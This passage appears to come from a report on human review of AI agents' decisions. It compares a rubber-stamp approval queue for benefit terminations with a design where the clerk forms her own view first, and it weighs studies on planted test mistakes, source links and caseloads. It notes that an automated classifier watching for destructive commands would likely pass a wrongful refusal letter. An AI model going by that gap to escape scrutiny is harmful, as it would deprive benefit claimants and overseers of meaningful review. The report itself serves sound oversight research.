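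This case is strong for coding, where the law seldom requires human approval, but weaker where the law does require it. A classifier that looks for destructive commands would probably pass a wrongful refusal letter, because sending refusal letters is the agent's normal job. Even a classifier that caught wrongful refusals could not supply the human involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22, or replace the clinician whom California requires. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The case for removing minor approval steps is therefore much stronger than the case for removing the final one.

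### Two designs for the same refusal

In the earlier example, an agent proposes to end a man's housing benefit because of income that was really his brother's. The tax entry has the right surname and address but the wrong date of birth.

In the formal design, the clerk opens a queue of 400 cases. His case is marked "Recommendation: end benefit", above a short summary and a finished letter. The tax entry is in an attachment two menus away. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she must write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. The summary does not mention the date of birth, so she agrees. The system records her name, the time and the word "reviewed".

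In the design that supports judgment, she first sees the man's application beside the tax entry and has to answer whether the income is his. She has a good chance of noticing the two dates of birth. The agent's recommendation appears only after she answers, with a link from each fact to its source and a list of what the agent did not check. Whether she ends or continues the benefit, she has to write one sentence that names the evidence. The agent drafts the letter after she has decided.

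| Feature | Formal design | Design that supports judgment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view | The clerk starts from the recommendation | She records her own view first | Tested with simpler decision aids, but not in these agent studies |
| Source documents | A summary, with the file elsewhere | Each fact links to its source | Tested on court files as part of a whole assistant |
| Effort | One click to agree, a written case to disagree | The same short reason either way | Proposed |
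| Planted test cases | None | Invented cases with known mistakes | Tested as a measurement, proposed as a remedy |
| Checks on agreements | Supervisors see only disagreements | A colleague rereads a random sample before letters go out | Audits can find errors, but their effect on reviewers is untested |
| Caseload | 400 files a day | 48 files a day, at ten minutes each | Proposed |

The evidence for linking facts to sources is the most relevant to the clerk, but it does not isolate the effect of citations. Worledge and colleagues compared students who had the whole assistant with students who had nothing, so other features may explain some of the benefit. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several displays on groups of 12 people. Their final version, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve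 their accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display, so a better display can also make people more confident when they approve a mistake.

Planted mistakes can measure what people miss, and both Anthropic and Dissanayake et al. have used them this way. Mitchell et al. also suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or retraining. Dissanayake's participants caught 28% of hidden mistakes before seeing their first results and 51% afterward. But they had also had more practice by then, and their confidence matched their performance no better than before.

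Requiring equal effort to agree or disagree is sensible, but it may not help. A clerk who must give a reason for every agreement may soon paste in the same sentence each time. The office would do better to ask for a detail specific to the file, such as the date of birth on the tax entry.

The main argument for a caseload limit is that more cases leave less time for each. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though they may have spent part of the extra time fixing the code. Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward volume. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever an employer measures.

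The supportive design is also expensive because it needs nine clerks. If linked sources saved as much time as they did for the law students, each clerk could read about 65 files, so seven would be enough, though recording a first view would take some of that time back. The formal design needs one clerk, and its records may look just as good unless a regulator asks what she actually read.
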